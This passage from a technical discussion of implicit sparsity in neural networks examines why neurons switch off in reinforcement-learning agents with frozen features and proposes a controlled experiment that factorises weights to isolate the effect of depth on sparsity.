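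Norton proposes three possible causes without choosing between them. ReLU neurons might create dynamics like those of a diagonal network, large steps might favour sparse solutions, or the constantly changing objective in reinforcement learning might keep the network from settling into a dense solution. All three would also apply to the networks with trainable convolutional layers, which stayed dense, so none of them can explain the difference unless freezing the features strengthens its effect.

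Norton followed three frozen Pong runs in which random action repeats became more common as the agent improved. All three had 14 active neurons after 5 million steps. By 30 million steps the counts had settled at 11, 7 and 5, but the average score didn't become positive until 35 to 105 million steps later. The neurons switched off before the agent had mastered the game, so mastery wasn't the cause.

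A simpler possibility is that early updates switch neurons off by accident. The frozen features are never negative, so a single update can lower a neuron's input on every screen. If the neuron then outputs zero on every screen, it gets no gradient and can't recover. When the convolutional layers can learn, changes in the features may reactivate it. Replacing the ReLU with a leaky version, as Mehta and colleagues did, would test this.

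The dense version trains three more layers than the sparse one, so the result doesn't suggest that more trained layers make a network sparser. But this isn't a fair test of depth, because freezing layers also changes the features available to the rest of the network.

### An experiment that would isolate depth

None of these studies varies depth while keeping width, data and optimizer fixed. The closest comparison in the work of Mehta and colleagues is between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which has three more convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 lost 84% of its filters with batches of 80, and VGG-19 lost 85% with batches of 64. The batch sizes and fully connected layers differ, and two of the three extra layers have 512 filters, like the layers that lose most filters in VGG-16. The difference of one percentage point is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of depth.

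A better experiment would change the number of factors in each weight without changing the functions that the network can express. Kolb and colleagues did this with weight decay, but testing the implicit effect of depth would require the same comparison without weight decay. One could write each weight in LeNet-300-100 as the difference of two products of N factors, as in the theory of diagonal networks. Ordinary training would be the N = 1 case.

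All versions should start from the same function. For example, a starting weight of 0.05 could be written as 0.051 − 0.001 at every depth, with equal factors within each product. Writing it as 10.05 − 10 instead would keep the starting function the same but make all the factors large, so every effective weight would move at nearly the same speed, as in ordinary training. Comparing the two starts would show whether the product of factors causes any difference between depths.

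Depth also changes the training speed. A weight of 0.05 written as a product of two factors responds to the same gradient about 10 times more slowly than an ordinary weight, and with three factors about 18 times more slowly. Researchers would therefore need to adjust the step size for each depth and stop every run at the same training loss, not after the same number of steps. Repeating the runs with half the step size would check for effects of large steps. Plain gradient descent on the whole data set would avoid the effects of Adam and gradient noise, which could be added later one at a time.

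One could multiply the factors together and then measure the effective density at several accuracy thresholds, the number of inactive neurons and the singular values of each layer. The distribution of weight sizes before training would show how many weights were small from the start.

If the results for diagonal networks carry over, density should fall as N rises from one to three when the factors start small, then change little as N rises further. When the factors start large, density should hardly depend on N. If density fell equally in both cases, something other than the lag of small weights would have to be the cause.

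Adding whole layers is closer to what engineers mean by depth, but it also gives the network more weights and lets it express new functions. Comparing extra ReLU layers with extra linear layers of the same width could separate these effects. If the linear layers are at least as wide as their neighbours, they multiply in more weights without changing which functions the network can express. If both kinds of layer made the network similarly sparse, the multiplication of weights would be the likely cause. If only the ReLU layers did, the new functions would be a better explanation.
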